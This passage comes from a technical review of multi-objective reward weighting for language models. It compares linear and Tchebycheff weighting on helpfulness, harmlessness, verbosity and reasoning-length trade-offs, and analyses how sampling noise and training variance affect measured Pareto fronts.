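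The paper shows that the shortest average length with no loss of accuracy is the mean of these minimums. Reaching it would cut token counts by a factor of 3.2 to 11.2, while asking the models to be concise cut them by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4. Fronts measured on models that allocate length this poorly may have dents that better allocation would remove.

### A preference as a direction

*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), which represents a user's preference as a direction in the plane of helpfulness and verbosity. A direction consists of two weights whose squares add up to one. The direction (1, 0) rewards only helpfulness, and (0.8, −0.6) also penalizes verbosity. Under (0.8, −0.6), an answer with a helpfulness of 70 and a verbosity of 60 scores 20, while a shorter answer at 60 and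 40 scores 24. Under (1, 0), the longer answer scores higher. Wang and colleagues never reward verbosity, because training for helpfulness already increases it.

They trained a reward model that scores both qualities from 0 to 100, then tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, by rejection sampling. For each prompt, they drew five directions, sampled 16 responses per direction and kept the response with the highest weighted score. They tuned the model on the kept responses, with the direction written into the system prompt. They repeated this for four rounds, each time restarting from the same initial model but sampling from the latest one.

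Wang and colleagues measured the front by averaging the scores on 2,000 prompts at each of ten directions. From the first round on, DPA's front dominated a DPO model trained from the same checkpoint, and each round moved the front further out. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, DPA was only competitive with DPO, and the researchers suggest this is because the judge's preferences differ from their reward model's.

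The front appears only as a plot, so its chord gaps are unknown, but the training method tends to produce a front that bulges outward. If every direction selects the best of the same n samples, and no scores tie, each selected policy has the same KL divergence from the sampling policy, ln n − (n − 1)/n. At equal KL, two independent Gaussian rewards of equal variance again give an arc instead of a straight line. This may not hold in later rounds, because each direction then samples from its own policy.

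DPA's directions also stop at (0.71, −0.71), where both weights have the same size, so the sweep may never reach answers short enough to test for a minimum length. Wang and colleagues do give an example of such a minimum, a very helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in very few words, which may not exist. This is a problem for methods that ask the user for target scores.

### A conciseness reward with a cap

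In a further test of their conditioned model on Llama 2, Zhong and colleagues added conciseness as a third reward, alongside helpfulness and harmlessness. They computed this reward with a formula instead of a reward model. An answer of up to 50 tokens gets 4 points, and a longer one gets 5 − length/50, which reaches zero at 250 tokens.

Because part of the conciseness reward is flat, a mixture of short and long answers can score lower than answers of equal length, even when the average length is the same. A 10-token answer and a 90-token answer average 50 tokens, but their conciseness scores of 4 and 3.2 average 3.6, while two 50-token answers score 4 each. If the reward fell at a constant rate from zero tokens, both pairs would have the same average score. If quality also levels off with length, the front already bulges outward, and the flat part of the conciseness reward adds to that bulge.

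The cap also removes some or all of a dent at the short end. Shortening an answer below 50 tokens adds no reward, so that part of the quality curve is not on the front. If answers to a prompt become useful after 40 tokens and then improve at a falling rate, the dent disappears. If they become useful only after 80 tokens, as in the example above, the dent shrinks, but the length of the best answer under linear weights still jumps from at most 50 tokens to about 149 as the weights change.

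Zhong and colleagues compared their conditioned model with parameter interpolation at 21 weightings. Their model had a hypervolume of 17,097, against 13,519 for interpolation. Its points were evenly spread, while most of the interpolated models were clustered in one corner. The three-dimensional plot of the results doesn't show how much the cap matters. Repeating the weight sweep with a threshold of 10 tokens would show whether the cap hides a non-convex region of the front.

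### Verbosity as a goal

MOD's HelpSteer experiment treats verbosity as something to increase. HelpSteer is a dataset of answers that people rated on five qualities, including helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. The experiment used DPO to tune a separate Mistral 7B model for each of these three, stopping training early to test how well MOD works with imperfect models. It then combined the models, giving each equal weight, and used Wang and colleagues' reward model to score the answers to 200 prompts.

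| Model | Helpfulness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for helpfulness | 66.74 | 44.43 |
| Tuned for verbosity | 63.12 | 44.90 |
| MOD blend | 67.29 | 45.59 |
| Interpolated blend | 65.85 | 41.93 |

The MOD blend beats both single-reward models on both scores, so those models are not the ends of a front and the chord gap is not meaningful. The model tuned for verbosity scored only half a point higher on verbosity than the model tuned for helpfulness, which fits the tendency of helpful answers to be long. The experiment also tested only one blend per method, which is too few to trace a curve.

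The ranking of the methods depends on whether verbosity counts for or against an answer. The experiment reports an average over all five qualities, so the interpolated blend's lower verbosity reduces its score. A user who wants short answers might prefer that blend, since it scores only 0.9 points lower than the helpful model on helpfulness and 2.5 points lower on verbosity.

### A front with every point in a table

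*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) lists the scores at every setting, so the shape of the front can be calculated. Erdogan tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with DPO, once for helpfulness and once for brevity, and added the two parameter updates to the original model. One version used ordinary training, and the other, tangent-space DPO, trained the updates on a linear approximation of the network, in which their effects on the output add up.

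In the widest sweep, the helpfulness update's coefficient was fixed at 1 and the brevity update's coefficient rose from 0 to 5. The table gives the scores from Wang and colleagues' reward model on 100 prompts. Lower verbosity counts as better when calculating the chord gap. The chord for tangent-space DPO starts at a brevity coefficient of 1.5, because every model with a smaller coefficient is worse on both scores than the model at 1.5 or the model at 2. The chord for ordinary DPO starts at a brevity coefficient of 0, where the model scores 51.30 and 49.54.

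| Brevity coefficient | Tangent-space DPO: helpfulness, verbosity | Chord gap | Ordinary DPO: helpfulness, verbosity | Chord gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 57.12, 57.33 | 0 | 50.06, 46.87 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 55.77, 51.74 | +0.04 | 39.21, 24.39 | −0.03 |
| 2.5 | 53.74, 44.08 | +0.09 | 34.89, 15.62 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 51.66, 37.12 | +0.11 | 33.32, 12.00 | −0.04 |
| 3.5 | 49.44, 31.04 | +0.10 | 33.20, 11.41 | −0.03 |
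| 4 | 47.76, 27.00 | +0.07 | 32.89, 10.64 | −0.03 |
| 4.5 | 46.56, 24.28 | +0.05 | 32.89, 10.01 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 44.68, 20.57 | 0 | 33.07, 9.95 | 0 |

The tangent-space front bulges outward everywhere. Near the short end, one more point of verbosity brings 0.51 points of helpfulness, and this return falls at every step to 0.24 at the long end, as saturation predicts. Only weight directions between about 14 and 27 degrees from pure helpfulness select a point between the ends. This range is less than a third of the 45 degrees that DPA covers.

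The ordinary DPO front has a shallow dent at its short end. Helpfulness barely changes between verbosity scores of 10 and 12, and above 12 it rises by more than 0.4 points per point of verbosity. The dent matches the minimum-length argument, but Erdogan describes ordinary DPO as unstable in this sweep, so the dent may instead come from updates that damaged the model. Reading the answers at a coefficient of 5 would show whether they are short and useless or garbled.

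The dent is also at most 0.8 points of helpfulness below the chord, much smaller than other errors in the table. With the helpfulness update alone, ordinary DPO scores 51.3 for helpfulness in this sweep and 31.5 in another. The same model should give nearly the same answers both times because Erdogan's evaluation always picks the most likely next token. The tangent-space bulge is only 1.4 points high, but random errors would rarely make the return fall six times in a row.

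### Accuracy and reasoning length

Models that write out their reasoning before answering have a similar trade-off between accuracy and the number of tokens they generate. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models with length penalties of different kinds and strengths. They plotted accuracy against average length, with one point per training run, for four math benchmarks and, with one of the models, two coding benchmarks.

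In many of these plots, accuracy rises with length, peaks and then levels off or falls. On the 2024 AIME, a hard math competition, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base with a length penalty scored 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens per answer. Without a penalty, the model scored 19.5% using more than 12,000. Only the rising part of such a curve belongs to the trade-off front, since models past the peak give longer answers that are no more accurate.

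The runs without a length penalty must have fallen short of the optimum, because exact training for accuracy alone could not produce a less accurate model than training with a penalty. Nohara and colleagues found that as answers get longer, the most common answer to each problem is more often correct, but individual samples vary more around it. A chord drawn from the model trained without a penalty would start too low and exaggerate the front's bulge.

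The rising part of the curve seems to flatten on most benchmarks, as expected from saturation, though the paper shows the curves only in figures. On the 2025 AIME, the hardest of the math benchmarks, accuracy kept rising over the whole range of lengths for two of the three models, from 27.4% to 35.6% and from 13.3% to 21.5%. Nohara and colleagues think even their longest answers may be too short for accuracy to peak on this benchmark.

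Many rewards that penalize length are not weighted sums of accuracy and average length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a standard reward that gives a correct answer 1 minus a small multiple of its length and a wrong answer 0. Suppose two models each solve half the problems with 1,000-token answers, but one spends 1,000 tokens on each failure and the other spends 9,000. They earn the same average reward, though their average lengths are 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. The geometry of weighted sums therefore doesn't apply when models trained this way are plotted by accuracy and average length.

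Other penalties use a different weight for each problem. The adaptive penalty that Nohara and colleagues used on all three models multiplies the penalty per token by the model's current accuracy on the problem, or by 1/16 if the accuracy is lower than that. The penalty per token is therefore 16 times as large on a problem the model always solves as on one it never solves. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also lets the weight change sign. It sorts the sampled responses to each question by length, then rewards length if the longer half is more accurate and penalizes it if the shorter half is.

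In theory, the policy with the best average accuracy at a given average length applies the same penalty to every token and gives up first on problems that need the most tokens for each gain in accuracy. A uniform penalty should therefore hurt hard benchmarks most. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), penalizing every reasoning step equally severely lowered accuracy on AIME problems. But the paper's own method, which sets a separate penalty for each step, matched the 53.4% average accuracy of a variant that spreads the total penalty evenly over the steps, using 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676. The evenly penalized model was therefore well inside the front, and a dent in its curve could come from how it allocated tokens.

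In *DLER* (2025), changing the form of the length penalty moved models along the front between accuracy and average length but did not move the front outward. One of these penalties gives no reward to any answer over a target length. Such a limit can select a point in a non-convex part of the front, which a penalty proportional to length cannot.

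## Direct comparisons of linear and non-linear weighting

If a front has a large dent, a rule that can select points inside the dent should beat linear weights when the rest of the training stays the same. In the only two closely matched comparisons, linear weights did slightly better. Several papers report that replacing fixed linear weights gave better fronts on language models, but those gains have more likely causes than a dent.

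### The Tchebycheff rule

The best-known non-linear rule is *weighted Tchebycheff*. The developer sets an ideal point at the best achievable score on every reward, then measures each model's shortfall from it on each one. The developer multiplies each shortfall by that reward's weight and chooses the model whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest.

The earlier helpful model scores (2.0, 0.4), the harmless one (0.8, 1.6) and the dented one (1.3, 0.9). The ideal point is (2.0, 1.6). With equal weights, each single-reward model has a largest weighted shortfall of 0.6, because it is 1.2 points short on one reward. The dented model is 0.7 points short on both, so its largest weighted shortfall is 0.35 and the rule picks it.

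The largest weighted shortfall is hard to minimize because only the worst reward counts at any moment. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) gives a convergence rate at which cutting the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many steps. A smooth version replaces the maximum with ν × log(sum of exp(weighted shortfall/ν)), where ν is a small constant. According to *Learning Where to Steer* (2026), this differs from the true maximum by at most ν times the logarithm of the number of objectives, or about 0.07 for two rewards and ν = 0.1. Training on the smooth version amounts to training on a weighted sum whose weights keep shifting toward the reward with the largest weighted shortfall.

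On a convex front, every point also maximizes some linear weighted sum, so linear and Tchebycheff weighting reach the same points under different weights. In the earlier example of a prompt with one complying and one refusing answer, Tchebycheff weighting without a KL penalty makes the probability of complying equal to the weight on helpfulness, so a weight of 0.3 gives 30% compliance. Linear weighting with β = 0.1 gives the same policy at a helpfulness weight of 0.458. Qiu and colleagues count this direct control as an advantage of Tchebycheff weighting on straight fronts, but it only makes the policy easier to steer and doesn't add any reachable points.

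Tests outside language models show that the choice of weighting rule matters when fronts are highly non-convex. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn to follow preferences, smooth Tchebycheff weighting gave the most robust hypervolume on such fronts. The ideal point was unknown, so the agents used a running estimate of it. But in *Learning Where to Steer*, which is about optimization with generative models, four rules reached the same front quality.

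### Two matched comparisons

Zhong and colleagues trained their conditioned model with each rule, using DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness. The best possible value of a DPO objective is zero, so they didn't have to estimate an ideal point. The table also includes parameter interpolation for reference. Weighted accuracy is the weighted sum of the two accuracies, averaged over the weightings tested.

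| Starting model | Method | Hypervolume | Weighted accuracy | Sparsity | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Linear | 0.322 | 63.9% | 0.30 | 2.51 |
| Llama 1 | Tchebycheff | 0.317 | 63.7% | 0.95 | 3.25 |
| Llama 1 | Interpolation | 0.319 | 63.2% | 0.48 | 2.88 |
| Llama 2 | Linear | 0.337 | 65.3% | 0.36 | 3.12 |
| Llama 2 | Tchebycheff | 0.334 | 65.2% | 0.53 | 3.71 |
| Llama 2 | Interpolation | 0.318 | 64.1% | 0.73 | 3.24 |

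Linear weights did better than non-linear weights on every measure for both models. Their hypervolume was 1.6% higher on Llama 1 and 0.9% higher on Llama 2. Weighted accuracy favors linear weights by construction because it scores each model with a linear sum, but hypervolume does not favor them in this way.

These are the accuracies on labeled pairs described earlier, which don't measure the front of average rewards. They can show only that neither rule ranked held-out pairs much better than the other. They also don't depend on how strongly a model favors the better response in a pair, but the DPO loss does, so even a dent in the front of losses might not show up in the accuracies.

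Tchebycheff training may also have been further from its optimum, because each step trains only on the objective that is currently worst. Zhong and colleagues list a single random seed for their DPO runs, so gaps this small may be noise. Under their theorem, both rules recover the whole front, so the results should have been nearly tied.

They did not report a Tchebycheff version of their reinforcement learning runs, because the maximum reward is hard to determine. The objective they wrote down for it also differs from applying Tchebycheff to average rewards, since it takes the largest weighted shortfall of each response and then averages. Take the three responses from before, scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), with an ideal point of (1, 1) and equal weights. If the shortfall is computed for each response, the balanced answer is best, with 0.3 against 0.5 for the others. If it is computed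 from average rewards, a coin flip between the other two is best, with 0.25. The per-response rule therefore gives up average reward to make each answer balanced. Some users would want that, but a plot of average rewards would show it as a loss.

### Claims that the front has a dent

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* (ICLR 2026) makes the most direct claim. It describes two failures on helpfulness and harmlessness: an "Optimization Gap", in which conflicting gradients lead to fragmented behavior across preferences, and a "Geometric Gap", in which linear weights cannot recover non-convex regions of the trade-off front. According to the abstract, fixing only one was not enough, and the paper proposes a method that combines meta-learning with a "geometry-aware" rule.

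The abstract doesn't give coordinates or the size of either gap. If a new weighting rule helps only in combination with better optimization, a dent in the front could explain this, but so could the extra weight the rule gives lagging rewards, which also changes the course of training. Finding a dent in raw rewards at a fixed β would not show that the dent is the cause, since linear weights can produce the models inside it.

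*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough check on the same pair of rewards. It reports average rewards for several methods at equal weights on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. It also reports them for the two single-reward models, so the chord gaps can be calculated. The labels on the single-reward models seem to be swapped, since the one labeled as tuned for helpfulness is less helpful than the other. The calculation therefore treats the more helpful model as the helpful end of the chord.

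| Method | 8B: helpfulness, harmlessness | Chord gap | 1B: helpfulness, harmlessness | Chord gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter interpolation | −0.68, −0.09 | −0.66 | −1.20, 0.08 | −0.93 |
| Rewards-in-Context (RiC) | 1.42, −0.10 | +0.26 | 0.85, −0.17 | +0.37 |
| GAPO | 1.72, −0.33 | +0.30 | 0.80, −0.18 | +0.32 |
| Tan and colleagues' method | 1.93, 0.18 | +0.61 | 1.08, 0.09 | +0.71 |

GAPO looks for updates that improve every reward at once. Interpolation produces the deepest dip in any of these studies, and its balanced model is less helpful than even the harmless one. But three other methods reached balanced points well outside the chord with the same rewards, so the dip comes from interpolation. The middle of the front itself has no dip that linear weights would miss. The exact gaps are less certain, because Tan and colleagues' balanced model slightly outscored the helpful model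 on helpfulness, which means the helpful model is not the true end of the front.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, argue that linear weights fail on fronts that dent inward, which they say may arise when tuning toward several rewards. Their evidence is a schematic drawing of such a front. They also object that linear weights treat two training responses with the same weighted score as equally good examples, even when their trade-offs are very different.

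Their method draws a ray in the plane of rewards and tunes the model on the example responses closest to it. With both rewards scaled from 0 to 1 and weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the ray runs from the ideal point (1, 1) through (0.3, 0.7). Along this ray, the rewards fall short of 1 in the ratio 7 to 3, so the weighted shortfalls are equal. The best Tchebycheff point lies where the ray meets the front, so for two rewards the method is close to Tchebycheff weighting applied to the choice of examples.

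The objection holds for choosing examples. A dataset is a finite set of responses, and if its outer edge dents inward, picking the highest weighted scores returns only responses at the ends. But a model tuned on examples from both ends can average between them, so the dent in the dataset does not create one in the front of policies.

Gu and colleagues report better results than five other methods on two tasks. However, their method also discards responses far from the edge of the data and adds a second round of tuning on newly generated responses. They note that most responses in the original dataset have middling scores, which would hold back any method that trains on all of it. The direction rule may therefore have contributed little to the gain.

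### Changing the weights during training

Lu and colleagues let the weighting change during training. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B on math problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Their baselines use three fixed weight settings.

After every step, one of their two methods calculates how much hypervolume the model adds to the best models saved so far, then multiplies the next step's reward by 0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(added hypervolume), which lies between 0.5 and 2. The multiplier is the same for all three rewards, so their relative weights never change. The method therefore still maximizes a fixed linear sum and cannot target a dent in the front. If training includes a KL penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β.

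Across three training algorithms and three weight settings, this method beat fixed weights on all three rewards in four of nine cases and had mixed results in the other five. On average, it gained 0.6 points of accuracy and 0.4 points of clarity, and its answers were 9 tokens longer. The standard form of GRPO, one of the three algorithms, divides rewards by their spread among the responses to a prompt, so multiplying all those rewards by the same number has no effect. If Lu and colleagues used that form, their GRPO differences, which reach 1.8 points of accuracy and 82 tokens, are variation between runs.

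Their other method starts from equal weights and raises the weight of a reward when its gradient is large or points the same way as the others. It did better than fixed weights on most measures. For these runs, including the fixed-weight baselines, they also switched to a decaying learning rate, removed the KL penalty from the rewards and effectively turned off the clipping that limits the size of each update. The table compares the original and changed training setups at the fixed weights that favor short, clear answers. Each cell gives accuracy, tokens per answer and clarity.

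| Algorithm | Fixed weights, original setup | Fixed weights, changed setup | Changing weights, changed setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.837, 650, 0.970 | 0.835, 842, 0.950 | 0.836, 650, 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | 0.778, 676, 0.985 | 0.755, 1,361, 0.825 | 0.802, 1,202, 0.868 |
| RLOO | 0.830, 565, 0.967 | 0.830, 824, 0.940 | 0.820, 701, 0.980 |

Fixed weights in the original setup nearly match the changing weights with GRPO, and they give much shorter answers with REINFORCE. The setup affected answer length more than the weighting rule did. Lu and colleagues also compared all methods at the same constant learning rate, and they report that the changing weights again did best overall.

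Two other results make a dent an unlikely cause. The changing weights settled at about 0.2 for conciseness, lower than in any of the fixed settings, yet the answers were shorter than those of the fixed-weight models in the same setup. A lower weight on conciseness should normally give longer answers, so the fixed-weight runs had probably not reached their optimum. Lu and colleagues also tried two models that always lost accuracy when their answers got shorter, and their methods gained little on these. If dents explained the gains, the gains should have been largest on such models, because a dent can only exist where the rewards conflict.

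The "fronts" in these experiments also come from checkpoints of one training run at one starting weighting, not from a sweep over weights. They show how quickly training improves the rewards, but they don't show which points linear weights can reach. Changing the weights doesn't always improve results either. PAMA, by He and Maghsudi, also replaces fixed weights, but it solved only 34% to 38% of the problems in a reimplementation by Lu and colleagues, compared with 76% to 84% for fixed weights.

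### Conflicting gradients

Training calculates a *gradient* for each reward, which is the direction to move the parameters to improve that reward. When two gradients partly oppose each other, following their weighted sum can improve one reward and worsen the other, even if a different update would improve both.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) addresses this with RACO, a method that builds on DPO. At each step, RACO adds a correction to the weighted sum of the gradients, favoring the reward that would otherwise gain least. It caps each reward's share of the correction at the weight the user gave it, because uncapped corrections favored the less important reward too much.

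RACO's baseline, DPO on a weighted sum of the losses, is RACO without the correction, so this is one of the better-matched comparisons. RACO did better, with the outermost front between summary quality and conciseness on Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, at five weightings. The labels in this task often conflict, since the better summary was also the longer one in 60% of the examples.

Yet the gain cannot come from reaching points that linear weights miss. Chen and colleagues prove that wherever RACO converges, the gradient of the same weighted sum of losses is zero, so RACO has the same target as its baseline and takes a different path to it. When they traded off summary quality against faithfulness, RACO's lead was also largest at lopsided weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the gain came from a dent in the front, it would be largest near the middle.

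The size of the gain is harder to judge. On helpfulness and harmlessness, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare answers from RACO and the weighted-sum baseline, for four models at three weightings each. RACO won 57% of the comparisons on average, and more than half in ten of the twelve cases. The percentages are consistent with 83 prompts per case, with ties counted as half. If so, the standard error is about 5.5 points, and only three of the twelve results are more than two standard errors above 50%.

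RACO also has a setting for the size of the correction, which Chen and colleagues set between 0.4 and 0.8 depending on the model family. At 0.8, an update can be up to 1.8 times as long as the weighted sum alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from faster training, which the baseline might also get from a higher learning rate.

Tan and colleagues blame local optima, where training stalls at a poor compromise because one reward would have to fall for a while before the others could improve. Their method changes the advantages that PPO calculates for each token. If a token is worse than expected on one reward but better on the others combined, the method shrinks that reward's penalty. For example, if a token has advantages of +0.5 and −0.3 and each reward has a weight of 0.5, a linear sum gives it 0.10. When the method's temperature is low, the penalty almost vanishes and the token gets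 about 0.25.

Tan and colleagues' test for a poor compromise would also flag good ones. It flags a point where the weighted gradients cancel but the other rewards would gain if one reward were allowed to fall. Wherever the weighted gradients cancel, whether the compromise between conflicting rewards is good or bad, giving up some of one reward improves the weighted sum of the others by the same amount, to first order. Their experiments could still show a real training benefit, but their theory does not show that linear weights had stalled anywhere.

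Their comparison with linear weights is also limited. The fronts include parameter interpolation, RiC and GAPO, but no separate training runs with fixed linear weights. The closest equivalent is their own method with the filter removed, which leveled off at lower rewards. They attribute this to early convergence.

The results also vary unevenly with temperature. The sum of the humor and helpfulness rewards was 2.72 at a temperature of 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5, where the filter does very little. A smooth effect of the filter would not produce this pattern, so part of it is probably variation between runs. The standard deviations in the paper's main table measure the spread across test prompts, not the variation between training runs.

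### Other reasons a new rule can win

Differences in reward scale can make linear weights look worse than they are. If helpfulness scores vary five times as much as harmlessness scores, equal weights act like weights of 0.83 and 0.17 on rescaled rewards. A method that rescales each reward first will look more balanced at "equal" weights, but linear weights of about 0.17 on helpfulness and 0.83 on harmlessness would have the same effect. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists one such method, GDPO, which normalizes each reward's advantages before summing them. It also notes that methods such as GAPO need a separate backward pass, the step that calculates gradients, for every reward. These methods therefore use more compute than a weighted sum for the same number of training steps.

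Input format can also matter. *UC-MOA* (2025) conditions a language model on utility functions, which describe a user's preferences, partly because models handle raw numerical weights poorly. A gain from the change in format would come from clearer instructions to the model, even if the utility functions are non-linear.

Evenly spaced weights also make poor use of the linear rule. Jiang and colleagues describe optimistic linear support, an established method that chooses each new set of weights based on the solutions found so far. None of the language model papers above reports using it as a baseline, so complaints about poor coverage may be due to the choice of weights.

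### How much linear weights lose

Only the two comparisons by Zhong and colleagues change the weighting rule and nothing else of substance. Linear weights were ahead in both, by 0.1 to 0.2 points of weighted accuracy. Both comparisons come from the same paper and use one seed and a metric that does not score the models' answers. The next closest comparison is by Chen and colleagues, in which the weighted sum lost by about 57 to 43 on average to a method that aims for the same optimum.

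The best estimate of the loss due to the shape of the front is therefore about zero, but it is very uncertain. None of these papers compares linear and Tchebycheff weights on the average rewards of generated answers at equal KL divergence. With so few runs, a loss of one or two percent of hypervolume could easily have gone unnoticed.

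## How sampling noise and training variance blur the shape

Every point on a plotted front is an estimate, and chance alone can put it on the wrong side of the chord. Several of the chord gaps in earlier sections were about 0.1 or smaller, and some methods beat others by only a percent or two of hypervolume. Whether these differences are meaningful depends on how far each point would move if the researchers repeated the experiment.

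### Three sources of error in one point

Suppose a study scores a model on 500 test prompts, with one sampled response to each, and plots the average. Another 500 prompts would contain a different mix of easy and risky requests. Running the same prompts again would produce different responses, because the model samples its words at random. A second training run would produce a different model, because a random seed determines the order of the training prompts and the responses sampled during training.

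Testing on more prompts shrinks the first two errors. Suppose the variance of a response's score is 1, with 0.6 from differences between prompts and 0.4 from random sampling. With 500 prompts and one response each, the variance of the average score is 1/500 = 0.0020. Averaging four responses per prompt cuts the sampling part to 0.1, which lowers the variance to 0.7/500 = 0.0014. Using the same 2,000 responses on 2,000 different prompts lowers it to 1/2,000 = 0.0005, so adding prompts helps more than adding responses per prompt.

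Evaluating one trained model on ten thousand prompts measures its rewards very precisely, but it doesn't show how much they would change with a different training seed. That precision is enough for a claim about a particular released model, but a claim that training toward two rewards produces a dent in the front also has to account for variation between seeds.

### The standard error of the chord gap

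The standard error of a model's average score is the typical distance between that average and the value that unlimited testing would give. It equals the standard deviation of the score across prompts, called the spread below, divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

The chord gap depends on six averages, two for each of the balanced, helpful and harmless models. At the middle of the chord, raising one of the balanced model's averages by a small amount, in rescaled units, raises the gap by the same amount. Raising one of the other four averages lowers the gap by half as much, because it moves an end of the scale. If every average has an independent standard error s, the variance of the gap is

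(1 + ¼ + ¼)s² + (1 + ¼ + ¼)s² = 3s²,

with one bracket per reward. The standard error of the gap is therefore √3 × s, or about 1.73s. Away from the middle it is slightly larger, about 1.91s at (0.9, 0.1). Treating the single-reward models as exact would give 1.41s, which is too small by almost a fifth.

With a spread of 1 and 500 prompts, s is 0.045 and the gap's standard error is 0.08, so a measured gap of 0.1 is hardly more than one standard error from zero. It takes about 1,200 prompts to put a gap of 0.1 two standard errors from zero, and about 4,800 for a gap of 0.05, since halving the gap quadruples the number of prompts needed. A study with that many prompts would still miss the true gap about half the time, because half of its measurements would fall short of the true value. Detecting the gap four times out of five takes about twice as many prompts, or 2,400 for a gap of 0.1 and 9,700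 for a gap of 0.05.

A spread of 1 means that scores vary from prompt to prompt by as much as the two single-reward models differ on average. A spread this large is more likely on a short front. In the earlier example with one complying and one refusing answer, the balanced model's helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.5. At β = 0.1 the single-reward models are 1 point apart, so the spread is 0.5. At β = 1 they are 0.46 apart, so the spread is 1.08.

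Conflict between the rewards, by contrast, reduces the noise in the gap. If the errors in a model's two averages have correlation ρ, the variance of the gap becomes 3s²(1 + ρ). The standard error falls to 1.22s at ρ = −0.5 and rises to 2.12s at ρ = +0.5. In the complying-or-refusing example, every response scores one point in total, so the correlation is −1 and the measured gap is zero in every sample.

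Local dents are much harder to confirm. The earlier point at (0.60, 0.62) lies 0.03 below the line between its neighbors, measured by the sum of the coordinates. It takes about 13,000 prompts for this gap to be two standard errors from zero.

### Scoring every model on the same prompts

These counts assume that each model gets its own prompts. If all three models answer the same prompts, part of the error cancels. Some prompts get low harmlessness scores whichever model answers, and a test set with many of them lowers all three averages together. The gap is the balanced model's average minus the mean of the other two averages, so an equal shift in all three leaves it unchanged.

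The table shows how many prompts are needed for a gap to be two standard errors from zero when the models share a given fraction of the variance.

| Shared part of the variance | Prompts for a gap of 0.1 | Prompts for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| Half | 600 | 2,400 |
| Four fifths | 240 | 960 |

How much of the variation in scores across prompts is shared by the models has to be measured. All three probably get similar harmlessness scores on a request for a pancake recipe. Their scores differ on a dangerous request, because the harmless model refuses and the helpful one may comply. That difference and the randomness in each response both remain in the gap's error. Once the shared variation cancels, sampling several responses per prompt helps more than it does for a single average.

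A researcher can find the error without estimating any of these parts. For each prompt, the researcher adds the balanced model's two rescaled scores and subtracts half the sum of the other models' scores. The standard deviation of the result across prompts, divided by the square root of the number of prompts, is the gap's standard error at the middle of the chord.

### What training variance adds

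Suppose retraining a model with a new seed typically moves each of its averages by 0.05 in rescaled units. If the three models come from separate runs, the gap then has a standard error of at least 0.087, however many prompts the study uses. Averaging over several seeds per model divides this figure by the square root of the number of seeds, so five seeds each, or 15 training runs, reduce it to 0.039. About 1,500 shared prompts are then enough to put a gap of 0.1 two standard errors from zero, if the models share half of the variance. For a gap of 0.05, even 12 seeds per model would leave a standard error of at least 0.025 from training alone, which is already half the gap before adding the error from sampling prompts.

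The figure of 0.05 is an assumption. There is little evidence from language models, though the differences between the GRPO runs of Lu and colleagues may be an example of this variation. Jiang and colleagues ran their control problems eight times. On the problem of driving an underpowered car up a hill, evenly spaced linear weights had a mean hypervolume of 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs, and their own method had 1.11 with 0.23. The difference of 0.22 is about 1.8 standard errors, so eight runs were too few to establish which method is better. Small control agents may vary more between runs than a large pretrained model with a KL penalty, which starts every run from the same pretrained parameters.

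Blended fronts and fronts from a conditioned model both look smooth even when a new training seed would move the whole curve. If a new seed moves the two single-reward models, a blend halfway between them moves by roughly the average of the two shifts. The chord between the two models moves with it, so the gap between the blend and the chord barely changes. A conditioned model comes from a single run, so its seed affects all of its points.

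### How selection pushes a front outward

On a straight front, an interior point has a negative measured gap about half the time. The fishing-and-wood task in *One Model for All*, whose true front is a straight line, shows the size of this effect. The total catch of fish and wood per episode averages 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1. The paper scores each policy on 20 episodes, so the average total has a standard error of 1.6. A perfect policy has an even chance of scoring beyond the true front, and the highest measured total among nine perfect policies would be about 102.

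Picking the worst point creates a false dent in the same way. If a study measures nine interior points on a straight front, with 500 separate prompts for each model and a spread of 1, the deepest measured gap averages about −0.1. A reader who searches the curve for its lowest point therefore needs stronger evidence of a dent than one who chose the point in advance. Testing nine points at an overall error rate of 5% requires a gap of about 2.5 standard errors, or −0.2 here.

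Studies usually drop every dominated point. Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, describes two errors that noise can cause in this step. A good solution can look dominated and be dropped, or a dominated solution can look good enough to stay. The points that remain are disproportionately ones that noise made look better than they are.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the resulting bias for procedures that keep a proposed change whenever it measures better. A change that is truly worse by one standard error passes only when measurement error favors it by more than one standard error, and among such changes that pass, the error averages 1.53 standard errors. Similarly, a model one standard error inside the front is plotted only when measurement error moves it past the front, and it then appears about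 half a standard error outside on average.

In the simulations of *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011), repeated noisy measurements of one solution formed an elliptical cloud, and the measured front consisted of the extreme points of such clouds. At higher noise levels, the fronts still looked reasonable, but remeasuring the chosen solutions did not reproduce those fronts.

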